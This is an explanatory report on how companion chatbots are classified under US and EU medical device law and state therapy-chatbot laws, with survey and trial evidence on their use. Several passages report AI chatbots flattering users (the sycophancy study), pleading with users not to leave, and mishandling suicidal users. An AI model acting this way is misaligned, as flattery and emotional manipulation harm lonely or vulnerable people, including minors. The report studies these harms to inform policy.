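# How companion chatbots are classified for regulation: health device, social network, game or a category of their own

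## What companion chatbots are and why their legal category matters

A companion chatbot is an AI system that sustains a personal, humanlike relationship with a user over many conversations. On Replika, one of the best known, the user names a virtual friend, chooses its clothes and may talk with it for years. On Character.AI, users can choose from characters that other people have made. Both run on large language models, as do general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which many people also use for company. Compan chatbots drew wide public attention in late 2024, when the mother of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company behind Character.AI. Legislators and regulators have since had to decide what sort of product a companion chatbot is. It resembles a health app in some ways and a social network or a game in others, but the older rules for those products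 weren't written with artificial friends in mind.

A few design features turn a chatbot into a companion. The character has a name, a steady personality and often an invented past. The system stores what the user has told it, brings it up weeks later, and fits its tone and topics to that person. It may send the first message of the day. It also generates messages about feelings, including some presented as its own. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), describes bots that plead with users who try to leave the conversation.

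Gennari and Palmieri (2026), in *AI Companions for Mental Health*, reduce the list to two properties, which they borrow from research on human-computer interaction. A companion is adaptive, in that it reacts to the individual user's preferences and situation, and engaging, in that it can start an interaction and respond on an emotional level. It is designed to form an emotional bond and a long-term relationship with the user. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship to a human, whatever its designer intended. Much of the legal difficulty starts with this difference. A strict reading of the first definition would exclude ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general tool, while the second includes it for everyone who treats it as a companion.

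### Four types

Gennari and Palmieri sort companions into four types. The first is the general-purpose chatbot. Its maker sells it for work or information, but it holds open-ended conversations and remembers preferences, and some users gradually form a relationship with it. The second type is companion-oriented systems such as Replika, where the product is emotional engagement. Their makers add persistent memory, a developing personality and game-like rewards to keep users attached. The third type is wellness-oriented apps, which offer mood tracking, coaching or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Their makers usually avoid medical claims. Companies develop and market the fourth type as medical devices for people with a diagnosed condition such as depression or cognitive decline.

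Gennari and Palmieri built their typology from desktop searches for the term "AI companion". They call it provisional and warn that a single product can belong to several types or move between them. All four types use much the same technology for memory, personalisation and emotional response, so a regulator who looks only at the technology will struggle to tell a licensed treatment from a virtual girlfriend.

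### How many people use them

Estimates of companion chatbot use vary widely, largely because researchers define the term differently. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reported the much-quoted finding that 72% of American teenagers had tried one and over half used them regularly. The survey covered 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 and used a broad definition. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the definition included any digital friend or character that a person can text or talk with at will, even tools such as ChatGPT and Claude that were not built as companions.

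The figures are much lower when researchers ask people what they use chatbots for. In a Pew Research Center study of U.S. teenagers, 16% used AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 U.S. adults, found that about half used chatbots at all. In the same survey, 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, 2026, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

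Children below the usual minimum age of 13 use chatbots too. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 67% had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. In October, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported later figures from the same organisation, which put the share for the youngest group at nearly half. In the earlier survey, 37% of the children who used any kind of AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of those said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

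Dedicated companion apps have many users, but far fewer than general assistants. A Chinese market bulletin, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), reported that the companion app Talkie had more than 30 million monthly users outside China in July 2026, while ChatGPT had about a billion. If just 3% of ChatGPT users used it for companionship, they would be about as numerous as all of Talkie's users. A law that covered only dedicated apps could therefore miss most people who use chatbots for companionship.

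### The evidence of harm and benefit

Harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been. Knox and colleagues consider two alternatives for the user, life without the companion and life with a more responsibly designed one. A case for banning companions needs evidence about the first comparison, but evidence about the second is enough to support a rule about design. Checking which comparison each study makes changes how one interprets the studies that policy writers cite most often.

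*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports two studies. In one, researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and similar states, and gave 4,076 users a short survey. Most users showed hardly any of these signs. A small group accounted for a disproportionate share, and a few of the heaviest users showed them in more than half of their conversations.

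The other study was a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice with daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on practical topics or no prompts. On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely than they began it, but socialised less with other people. Those who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users showed more emotional dependence.

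Every participant used ChatGPT, so the average fall in loneliness over the four weeks might have happened without it. Participants were also not assigned to heavy use but chose it, and lonely people may well choose it more often. Policy discussions tend to omit this caveat. Bernstein, for example, cites the study for the claim that heavy, long-term use "increases loneliness and reduces well-being", although the trial lasted only a month and the link with heavy use is a correlation.

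*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides a firmer causal result on the narrower question of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The researchers gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour, and the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. In one set of posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

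Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects of such agreement. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, over eight turns. The sycophantic version left them about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say that they would use it again. In the other experiments, which used written scenarios, a warm tone made no significant difference to people's judgements, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI. The second result gives reason to doubt that an AI label would protect users.

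Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a version of the chatbot, so they can attribute the change to sycophancy. They can conclude little about lasting relationships, because each participant had only one encounter, the "dependence" in the title refers to a stated intention to return, and the models were general-purpose. The experiments also compared only a chatbot that endorsed the user's conduct with one that disapproved of it, without a neutral condition.

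The best-known finding of benefit comes from an older study, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. About 90% counted as lonely on a standard scale. Thirty, or 3%, said without prompting that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among those who mentioned an effect on their human relationships, about three times as many thought Replika had encouraged contact with other people as thought it had replaced that contact.

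Thirty unprompted statements of that kind deserve to be taken seriously, but they don't establish how often Replika saves lives. The students described their own experience, there was no control group, and people whom Replika had harmed or bored had probably stopped using it before the invitation went out. Replika has also changed since the students answered in late 2021, when it combined its language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Other companions may have neither feature. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, a review from June 2026, compares the Replika result with a test of 29 commercially available chatbots, in which none responded adequately to a crisis.

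Surveys of the wider population suggest that many people notice no effect on their loneliness. In a poll of 496 Americans, reported in Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), 45% said chatbots had not changed how lonely they felt, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, and 5% said chatbots had made it worse. Among children, more frequent AI use is clearly linked to loneliness. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who rarely or never used AI. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the cause could run either way, since lonely children may seek out AI or AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping.

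The experiments support rules about particular design choices, especially sycophancy, more strongly than they support taking companion chatbots off the market. They also provide little evidence about minors, the group that worries legislators most. The students in the Replika survey were all adults, the average age in the sycophancy experiments was 38, and the largest age group in the ChatGPT trial was 31 to 40.

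### What a legal category decides

A companion chatbot's legal category determines who has to prove that it is safe or harmful, which matters a great deal when the evidence is this unsettled. In American law, as Bernstein describes it, a company that sells drugs or medical devices must generally show that they are safe and effective before they reach the market. A company that sells software doesn't have to do this unless it intends the software for a medical purpose. Otherwise, someone else has to show that the product is harmful, usually after the harm has happened. Whoever carries the burden of proof is likely to lose when studies are inconclusive, so the doubts described above could keep a companion off the market if it were classified as medical, but allow it to stay on sale as an ordinary consumer product.

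The category also determines which regulator is responsible. A medical agency has staff who can assess clinical trials, a consumer authority knows about advertising and subscription traps, and an online safety regulator knows about content moderation. Each will tend to find the problems that its staff are trained to recognise and that it has the power to investigate.

Remedies vary just as much. A health regulator may be able to order a recall, which takes a product off the market until the maker has fixed it. Bernstein points out that most recalls are voluntary and that the power to order one works mainly as a threat that gives companies a reason to test before they launch. Other regimes rely on fines, age ratings or warnings. Some new American chatbot laws include a private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for an official to act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view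 from DC*, notes one in Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a stronger one in Oregon's SB 1546, with damages set by the statute.

A product can fall under several regimes at once. In the European Union, consumer law covers a companion chatbot whether or not it is also a medical device. Gennari and Palmieri argue that the choice of main category still matters, because treating companions as ordinary digital services protects developers and leaves users with risks that nobody has explained to them.

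### Four kinds of test

Lawmakers have four broad ways of deciding whether a product belongs in a category, and many actual rules mix them.

Under the oldest test, officials classify a product by the purpose its maker states in the labels, advertising and instructions. Medical device law in the United States and Europe largely works this way. Companies like the test because they know before launch how their product will be classified. The test's weakness is that companies write the evidence used to classify their own products.

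Officials applying a test of actual function look at what the product does and how people use it. Gennari and Palmieri want medical device law to move in this direction. Such a test would be harder to evade, but also harder to apply in advance. One user may search for information with the same chatbot that another confides in, and the maker may not learn how each uses it until after months of conversations.

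A capability test classifies a chatbot by its technical features. Washington's definition leans this way, referring to "adaptive, human-like responses" and to relationships that continue across multiple interactions. Officials can check such features without reading private chats, but the test's breadth is a problem. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a shop's customer service bot could qualify as a companion if the company made it chatty enough to build brand loyalty.

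The remaining approach is based on the audience. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities must judge a practice aimed at a vulnerable group by that group's characteristics, so a claim that would not mislead an adult may still mislead a lonely fourteen-year-old. Washington's law likewise restricts certain manipulative techniques only when the user is a minor. This approach depends on knowing who the users are, and the survey figures for children under 13 suggest that an age limit in the terms of service is poor evidence of users' ages.

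### The example app

We can compare the regimes on the same facts by applying each to an invented app. The app runs on phones and the web, requires a monthly subscription and is rated 13+. Each subscriber has one persistent character, which remembers earlier conversations and refers to them. The character starts a daily mood check-in, which the company advertises as helping people "feel calmer". Subscribers can also create other characters and make them available to other users. Subscribers rise through levels and can buy gifts for their character with real money.

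In Gennari and Palmieri's typology, it is a companion-oriented app with a wellness feature attached. Its stated purpose is companionship plus a vague promise of calm, and the company never mentions anxiety or depression. Its actual use will vary, since some subscribers will treat the check-in as a pleasant habit while others will tell the character things they have told no doctor. The app clearly meets the capability test, because it is built to remember users, seem humanlike and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Its age rating admits teenagers from 13 upwards, and younger children can presumably get in by giving a false date of birth.

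## Medical device rules and the test of intended use

Whether a companion chatbot counts as a medical device depends mostly on what its maker says it is for. For the example app, the answer depends on the words "feel calmer", the company's only claim about health. In the United States and Europe, a company that words such claims carefully can sell a chatbot for emotional support without showing a regulator that it is safe or effective.

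### The American test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device only if it meets the definition in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The part relevant to chatbots covers products whose makers intend them to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. This includes mental illness, so a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a device, even if it produces only text.

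The 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the definition of a device in December 2016. It added section 520(o)(1)(B), which excludes software whose purpose is to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle, provided that purpose is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document that replaced a 2019 version on 6 January, explains how officials apply this exclusion. It does not bind the agency or companies. In it, the FDA says it does not intend to examine products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk to users and other people.

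For the first condition, the FDA accepts claims about weight, fitness, relaxation and stress, mental acuity, self-esteem, sleep and sexual function, as long as they mention no disease. A company may also name certain chronic conditions, but only to say that healthy habits "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with" them, and only where experts generally accept the link. One of the FDA's examples is software that records a user's sleep, work and exercise, which may help the user live well with anxiety.

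A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that these two sorts of claim have different legal standing. Software that makes only general health claims falls outside the statute, whereas software that makes a permitted claim about a disease is left alone only because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules, a decision it could reverse without Congress. The FDA's list does not mention friendship or loneliness, and it hardly needs to, because a maker that promises only friendship has made no medical claim.

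To meet the second condition, low risk, a product must not pierce the skin, be an implant, or use a technology that could endanger people unless specific regulatory controls apply. The FDA's examples of products that fail include physical hazards such as sunlamps, lasers, implants promoted for self-image or sexual function, and electrical brain stimulation. A sycophantic chatbot talking with a suicidal teenager could arguably fail the third criterion, though none of the examples involves conversation. The statutory exclusion, as the FDA quotes it, contains no risk condition. The agency would therefore struggle to regulate a chatbot because of risk alone if its maker claimed only that it relieves stress.

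If a product counts as a medical device, its maker may have to register it, notify the FDA before selling it, follow labelling rules, run a quality management system and report injuries. The requirements depend on the type of device.

### How one word changes the result

The sentences below are invented advertisements modelled on the FDA's examples. The software behind both sentences in a row could be identical.

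| Outside device regulation | Within the device definition |
|---|---|
| "A companion who helps you manage stress" | "A companion who helps you manage depression" |
| "A nightly chat to help you sleep" | "A nightly chat to treat your insomnia" |
| "Tracks your routine, which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety" | "Tracks your routine, which helps treat anxiety" |

The last distinction, between "living well with anxiety" and "treating anxiety", is the hardest to defend. Although a lawyer can tell the two phrases apart, an anxious person browsing an app store will probably expect the same help from an app described either way.

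The FDA looks at more than advertising. In a passage on wearable sensors, it lists features that disqualify a wellness product even if they appear only in the user interface or in how the product functions, such as diagnostic thresholds, treatment guidance and prompts for specific clinical action. If the list applies to chatbots too, a mood check-in that displayed a depression score would be disqualified however it was advertised. The list's scope is unclear, however, because it also bars any reference to a specific disease. That can't be a rule for every wellness product, since the FDA's own example mentions anxiety.

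The passage also permits a notice that a professional evaluation may be helpful, if the notice names no disease and recommends no treatment. By analogy, a companion chatbot could probably suggest that a distressed user see a doctor without being classified as a medical device.

### Evidence of intent beyond the label

A disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether a chatbot is a medical device. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an essay by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile for Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, explains that the FDA looks for the maker's objective intent and may draw on any relevant source, including the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the maker's knowledge of how customers use it. One medical function is enough to bring a product within the agency's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

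On this reading, a companion company's own usage data could count against it. If its analysts report that thousands of subscribers use the character to cope with diagnosed depression, and the company then adjusts the character to keep them talking, officials have some evidence of a purpose that the advertisements don't mention. So far this is a theory about what the FDA could do. In September 2026, the trade publication MedTech Dive surveyed the agency's plans for generative AI and reported that commercial chatbots didn't currently fall under its purview.

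### The advisory committee's imaginary chatbot

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a product that would plainly be a device. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a patient diagnosed with major depressive disorder has bouts of tearfulness under stress. The patient doesn't want to see a therapist but will try a prescription chatbot at home. The chatbot uses a large language model to imitate a conversation with a therapist, and is for adults aged 22 and over who are not already in therapy.

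The FDA then changed the scenario in stages, asking about selling the chatbot over the counter, letting it diagnose depression on its own, extending it to other sadness-related disorders in people without a depression diagnosis, and offering it to patients aged 21 or younger.

Panel members saw some value in the prescription version, especially where therapists are scarce, but many wanted a clinician to supervise it. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, said a doctor who prescribed the chatbot would need feedback on how the patient was doing. He would not consider an over-the-counter version for moderate or severe depression without a healthcare provider involved. Ray Dorsey of the Atria Health and Research Institute wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. When the panel discussed children, its chair, Ami Bhatt, said the members were so concerned that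 they didn't know what to say.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, asked whether a trial should compare the chatbot with medication, a walk, or a chat about something unrelated to health. Research on loneliness has the same problem of choosing a comparison. Torous also proposed that regulators assume the worst outcomes for each chatbot until its maker proves that it avoids them.

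The law firm Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports the committee's advice that trials should use validated measures of depression, count suicidal thoughts and self-injury as safety events, and exclude as few people as possible, so that participants resemble real patients. Makers should measure how often the chatbot misses signs of harm. They should test it under clinical supervision before allowing it more independence. Once it is on sale, they should track how much people use it and how they fare, and give patients and clinicians a way to report incidents. The committee also wanted one-tap access to urgent help, reminders that use is time-limited, and controls against addictive engagement.

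Few companion apps could follow this advice and remain the same product, because a companion subscription makes money for as long as the relationship lasts, whereas a course of treatment ends. But the committee was advising on a chatbot with an openly medical purpose. Jessica Jackson of Mental Health America said that the over-the-counter version sounded more like a wellness app than a therapy device, and that the FDA would have to define therapy before it could regulate a therapy device. The agency hasn't published such a definition, and some states have meanwhile begun to restrict therapy chatbots through professional licensing laws.

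### What the FDA has authorised

In September 2026, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 authorisations, none of them for a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from the maker of a wellness app. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive the same month that the FDA had not authorised a generative AI device for any purpose.

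The mental health software that the FDA has authorised is narrower. Moen's example is Motivista, a prescription program without conversational AI, which the agency cleared in July 2026 for certain symptoms of schizophrenia. A generative product has come closest to premarket authorisation through TEMPO, a pilot that exempts companies from that requirement while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

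### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency says that the paper is a request for early input, not draft guidance or a change of policy. The paper contains 26 questions and a proposed way to measure risk along two axes.

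*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two axes. The first covers what the software does, from giving information without directing the user, to directing an action, to taking one under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The second covers the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) illustrates the first axis by contrasting a risk score for future heart trouble with an instruction to seek emergency care.

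Companion chatbots fit this grid badly. A message such as "I missed you today" doesn't tell the user to do anything, and it can't be incorrect in the way that a drug dose can. Emotional dependence, if it develops, comes from hundreds of such messages, each harmless when read alone. A companion chatbot that encouraged dependence could still be rated lowest-risk on the grid as long as it avoided giving advice.

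The paper's ideas for testing would suit a therapy chatbot better. The FDA is considering a competence assessment loosely modelled on how doctors qualify, with standard benchmarks followed by some form of clinical confirmation. The agency is also asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory specialist, notes that the FDA has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

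The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA left open which chatbots are devices, a more basic question for the makers of companions. The agency also did not explain how the grid relates to its existing device classes, or what evidence it would expect in each part of it. Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

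The FDA received more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, asks officials to apply the statutory definition and its exclusions before they consider risk, and not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it directly. It also warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing the risk.

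Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of AI companions whether or not companies market them for health. A new risk grid would not be enough to achieve that, because the FDA can regulate a product as a device only if it can show that the product has a medical purpose.

### The European test

European law applies almost the same test under the name "intended purpose". The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, illustrate the principle with a wooden stick, which is a food accessory when sold for ice lollies and a medical device when sold for holding down a patient's tongue.

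Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, both under the older directive that the regulation replaced, established how much the purpose matters. *Brain Products* (2012) concerned equipment that recorded brain activity but was not sold for medical use. The court held that equipment for investigating a bodily process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though it never acts on the body. Gennari and Palmieri conclude from these cases that the manufacturer's stated purpose is decisive whenever a product's medical nature is in doubt. *Snitem* supports their opponents less than *Brain Products* does, since the court looked closely at what a particular function did with a patient's data.

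Once software qualifies as a device, its class determines how much checking it needs. Under Rule 11, the main rule for software, the class depends on the decisions the software informs and how much harm an error could cause.

| Class | Typical software | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medical software that no higher class covers | The maker certifies it |
| IIa | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment | An independent body reviews some of the documents |
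| IIb | Same, where an error could seriously worsen someone's health | Wider review, with audits |
| III | Same, where an error could cause death or irreversible harm | Full review and audits |

Gennari and Palmieri conclude that a companion chatbot with a medical purpose would fall into Class III if its maker could not rule out a death. Suicide is an obvious possibility when a chatbot treats depression. Its maker therefore faces either no medical review or the strictest available, depending on the purpose the maker states for it. A product in Class IIa or above also counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act.

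Hardly any chatbots have taken that step. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a September 2024 count of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots. None had approval in the EU, the United States or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts. A chatbot called Prof. Valmed has since obtained Class IIb certification in Europe for supporting decisions on diagnosis and treatment. It retrieves its answers from a controlled database of documents, which makes them much easier to trace and validate than free conversation. Marsfeldt and colleagues know of no purely generative chatbot with a certificate.

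### Which design choices matter

Marsfeldt and colleagues studied how small changes in a chatbot's design affect its status under Europe's medical device regulation. Two specialists in human-computer interaction listed and assessed design choices for a chatbot that supports people after a stroke. Four legal scholars then reviewed their assessments over three rounds until everyone agreed. These are expert readings of the regulation, and a regulator might disagree, but they are more concrete than anything in the FDA's discussion paper.

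The patient group and setting strongly affect whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. Advice to take a daily walk is ordinary wellness advice when a chatbot gives it to the general public, but it may count as therapy if the chatbot is for stroke survivors and presents walking as a way to recover movement. How far a reply guides action also matters. A chatbot can explain that a drooping face may indicate a stroke without becoming a device. If it assesses a user's own symptoms and sends that person to hospital, it is performing triage, which suggests a medical purpose. General advice to consult a clinician does not imply such a purpose.

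Sending unprompted messages does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device, but unprompted advice can make a borderline chatbot count as one. A generic tip of the day is unlikely to have that effect, while a reminder based on the user's known high blood pressure probably would.

Under this analysis, a chatbot's personality and warmth matter very little to whether it is a medical device, unless they suggest medical authority. Personalised advice does not automatically make it a device either. Companions are therefore harder to regulate through medical law, because none of the features that make a chatbot a companion is enough to make it a medical device.

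Marsfeldt and colleagues think that an occasional doctor-like reply would not change a product's classification, but that regulators could reassess it if its replies repeatedly departed from its stated purpose. Regulators would need to see many private conversations to discover such a pattern.

### The case for classifying by function

Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to keep intended use as one factor, but to give less weight to the stated purpose and more to what a companion does, how its maker can expect people to use it and what risks follow. Their main complaint is that both legal systems reward a company for making its product as much like therapy as possible without calling it therapy.

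They propose five indicators that a companion needs scrutiny under health law:

- It responds to distress, trauma or self-harm with tailored guidance or reassurance.
- Its conversations resemble counselling, for instance by offering coping strategies or helping users to reframe their thoughts.
- It adapts to the user's history or apparent psychological state.
- Its maker can foresee that people will rely on it in place of professional care or alongside it.
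- Its users are likely to include minors or people in distress.

No single indicator is decisive, and Gennari and Palmieri don't say how many would be enough. Almost every companion adapts to its user, and most will attract some vulnerable people, so classification depends mainly on the other three indicators. Regulators could check the first two of these before launch by running scripted conversations about panic or self-harm and examining the replies. That partly answers the objection that a company can't know a product's function until people have used it. The third, foreseeable reliance, is harder to establish without surveys or data from the company.

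In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) draw on the research institute Data & Society's studies of everyday chatbot use. They found that people regularly use language models as mental health tools, whatever the developers call them, and come to depend on them in ways unlike their use of older digital health devices. They argue that the wellness label no longer matches the risk if a chatbot imitates a session with a clinician or delivers structured psychotherapy.

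Martin and Peile reach a similar result without changing the law. They discuss ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to help users understand test results and prepare for appointments, with a notice that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. They argue that people will use it for diagnosis anyway, and that if OpenAI does not build in restrictions to stop them, that omission is a deliberate design choice and evidence that diagnosis is an intended use.

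The last step of that argument is its weakest: a maker can foresee a use, and even fail to prevent it, without intending it.

A rule that treats a chatbot as a medical device because its maker has not restricted health conversations could also backfire. A company could avoid device status by making its chatbot refuse all talk of symptoms or distress, which would leave some users with nobody to tell about them.

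### The case against

*Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues against extending medical device regulation to mental health chatbots. It says these chatbots offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and help with reframing thoughts, and that their makers don't claim to treat any specific condition. Products that do make such claims, such as Rejoyn and DaylightRx, are already regulated as devices. The article argues that regulating the others would raise the price of a cheap service that is available at any hour, in a country short of therapists.

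The only cost the article quantifies is an annual registration fee of $11,423, which a successful app could easily afford. Trials of the kind the advisory committee described would cost far more, so the worry about price is reasonable even though the fee is poor evidence for it. Gennari and Palmieri also note that the few clinically validated products of this type, such as Woebot, have struggled to stay on the market.

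The claim that these chatbots treat no disease is harder to defend. As proof of their value, the article cites a 51% reduction in depressive symptoms among users of a chatbot called Therabot. If a chatbot can do that, whether it is a wellness product or a treatment depends only on what its maker claims.

### General-purpose chatbots

Neither approach works well for ChatGPT and Claude. In a survey cited by Stanford HAI (2025), 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health purposes. The intended use test doesn't cover the ordinary versions of these products, because their makers sell them for general tasks. The FDA therefore requires permission for a small app that advertises help with depression, but not for a far larger service whose users discuss depression every day.

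Classification by function has the opposite problem of covering too much. ChatGPT remembers users, responds to distress and foreseeably replaces some professional care, so it would meet most of Gennari and Palmieri's indicators. Treating the whole product as a device would bring essay writing and computer code under medical quality rules. American law allows the FDA to look at one software function at a time, but this works better for a separate service such as ChatGPT Health than for a user who asks for a recipe and then mentions a wish to die in the same chat.

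The Stanford comment suggests requiring companies to designate a separate therapy version with stricter safety duties, so that officials would know what to test. However, users who disliked the restrictions could stay with the ordinary version, and the comment predicts that people will keep seeking support wherever they can find it.

The most workable approach is to interpret intended use broadly and apply the test to each of a chatbot's functions separately. Medical device rules could then cover a therapist persona or a structured course of psychotherapy, even if the chatbot carries a disclaimer. They would leave ordinary companionship, including its risks of dependence, to other areas of law.

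### The example app

The example app is not a medical device in the United States. "Feel calmer" is a claim about relaxation, which the FDA permits, and companionship is not a medical purpose. The app is very probably not a medical device in the EU either, since it targets no patient group and its daily check-in is triggered by the time of day rather than a diagnosis. A depression score after each check-in, or an advertisement promising relief from an anxiety disorder, could make it a medical device in both places.

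It is less clear how the test applies to characters that subscribers share. Suppose a subscriber publishes a "trauma therapist". The company didn't write the character, but if it promotes the therapist on its home page, that promotion is a circumstance of distribution and becomes evidence of the company's own intent.

Under Gennari and Palmieri's indicators, the app would probably need a health assessment because it keeps information about its users, allows teenagers to use it and invites users to report their moods every day. Much would then depend on how the character responds when someone reports a bad mood.

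## Therapy licensing laws and the proposal for public health approval

A state can regulate companion chatbots as a health matter without classifying them as health devices. American states decide who may practise therapy and medicine, and since 2025 several have used that power against chatbots that act as therapists. Bernstein's proposal goes much further and would require companies to prove that a companion chatbot is safe before selling it, whether or not it offers anything like therapy.

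### State laws on therapy chatbots

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists at least eight state laws devoted to mental health chatbots. Nevada, Utah and Illinois passed theirs in 2025, and Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado but omits Delaware and Utah. Utah allows such chatbots under conditions.

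Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars companies from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or detect emotions, so a company can't comply by hiring a therapist to supervise a chatbot that does these things. The act has no exception for FDA-authorised software.

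Illinois defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" could cover many services that most people wouldn't call treatment. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Peer support has to come from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, so a companion company would have to rely on the self-help exemption. It is unclear whether that exemption, which plainly covers a workbook, also covers a chatbot that replies to users and remembers what they said last week.

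Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) contains two bans on companies. The first bars a company from stating or implying that its chatbot can provide professional mental health care, or that any avatar is a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor, and from knowingly programming the chatbot to make such claims. The second covers any system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a human did it. ChatGPT can imitate a therapist on request, but OpenAI could argue that it programmed a general assistant, and a companion company could make a similar argument.

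Utah lets companies sell these chatbots but regulates them. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one whose conversations resemble the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist, and which the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, can provide therapy or help a user manage or treat a mental health condition. The supplier must disclose that the chatbot is an AI before first use, again after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell what users type, or use it to choose advertisements for anything except the chatbot itself.

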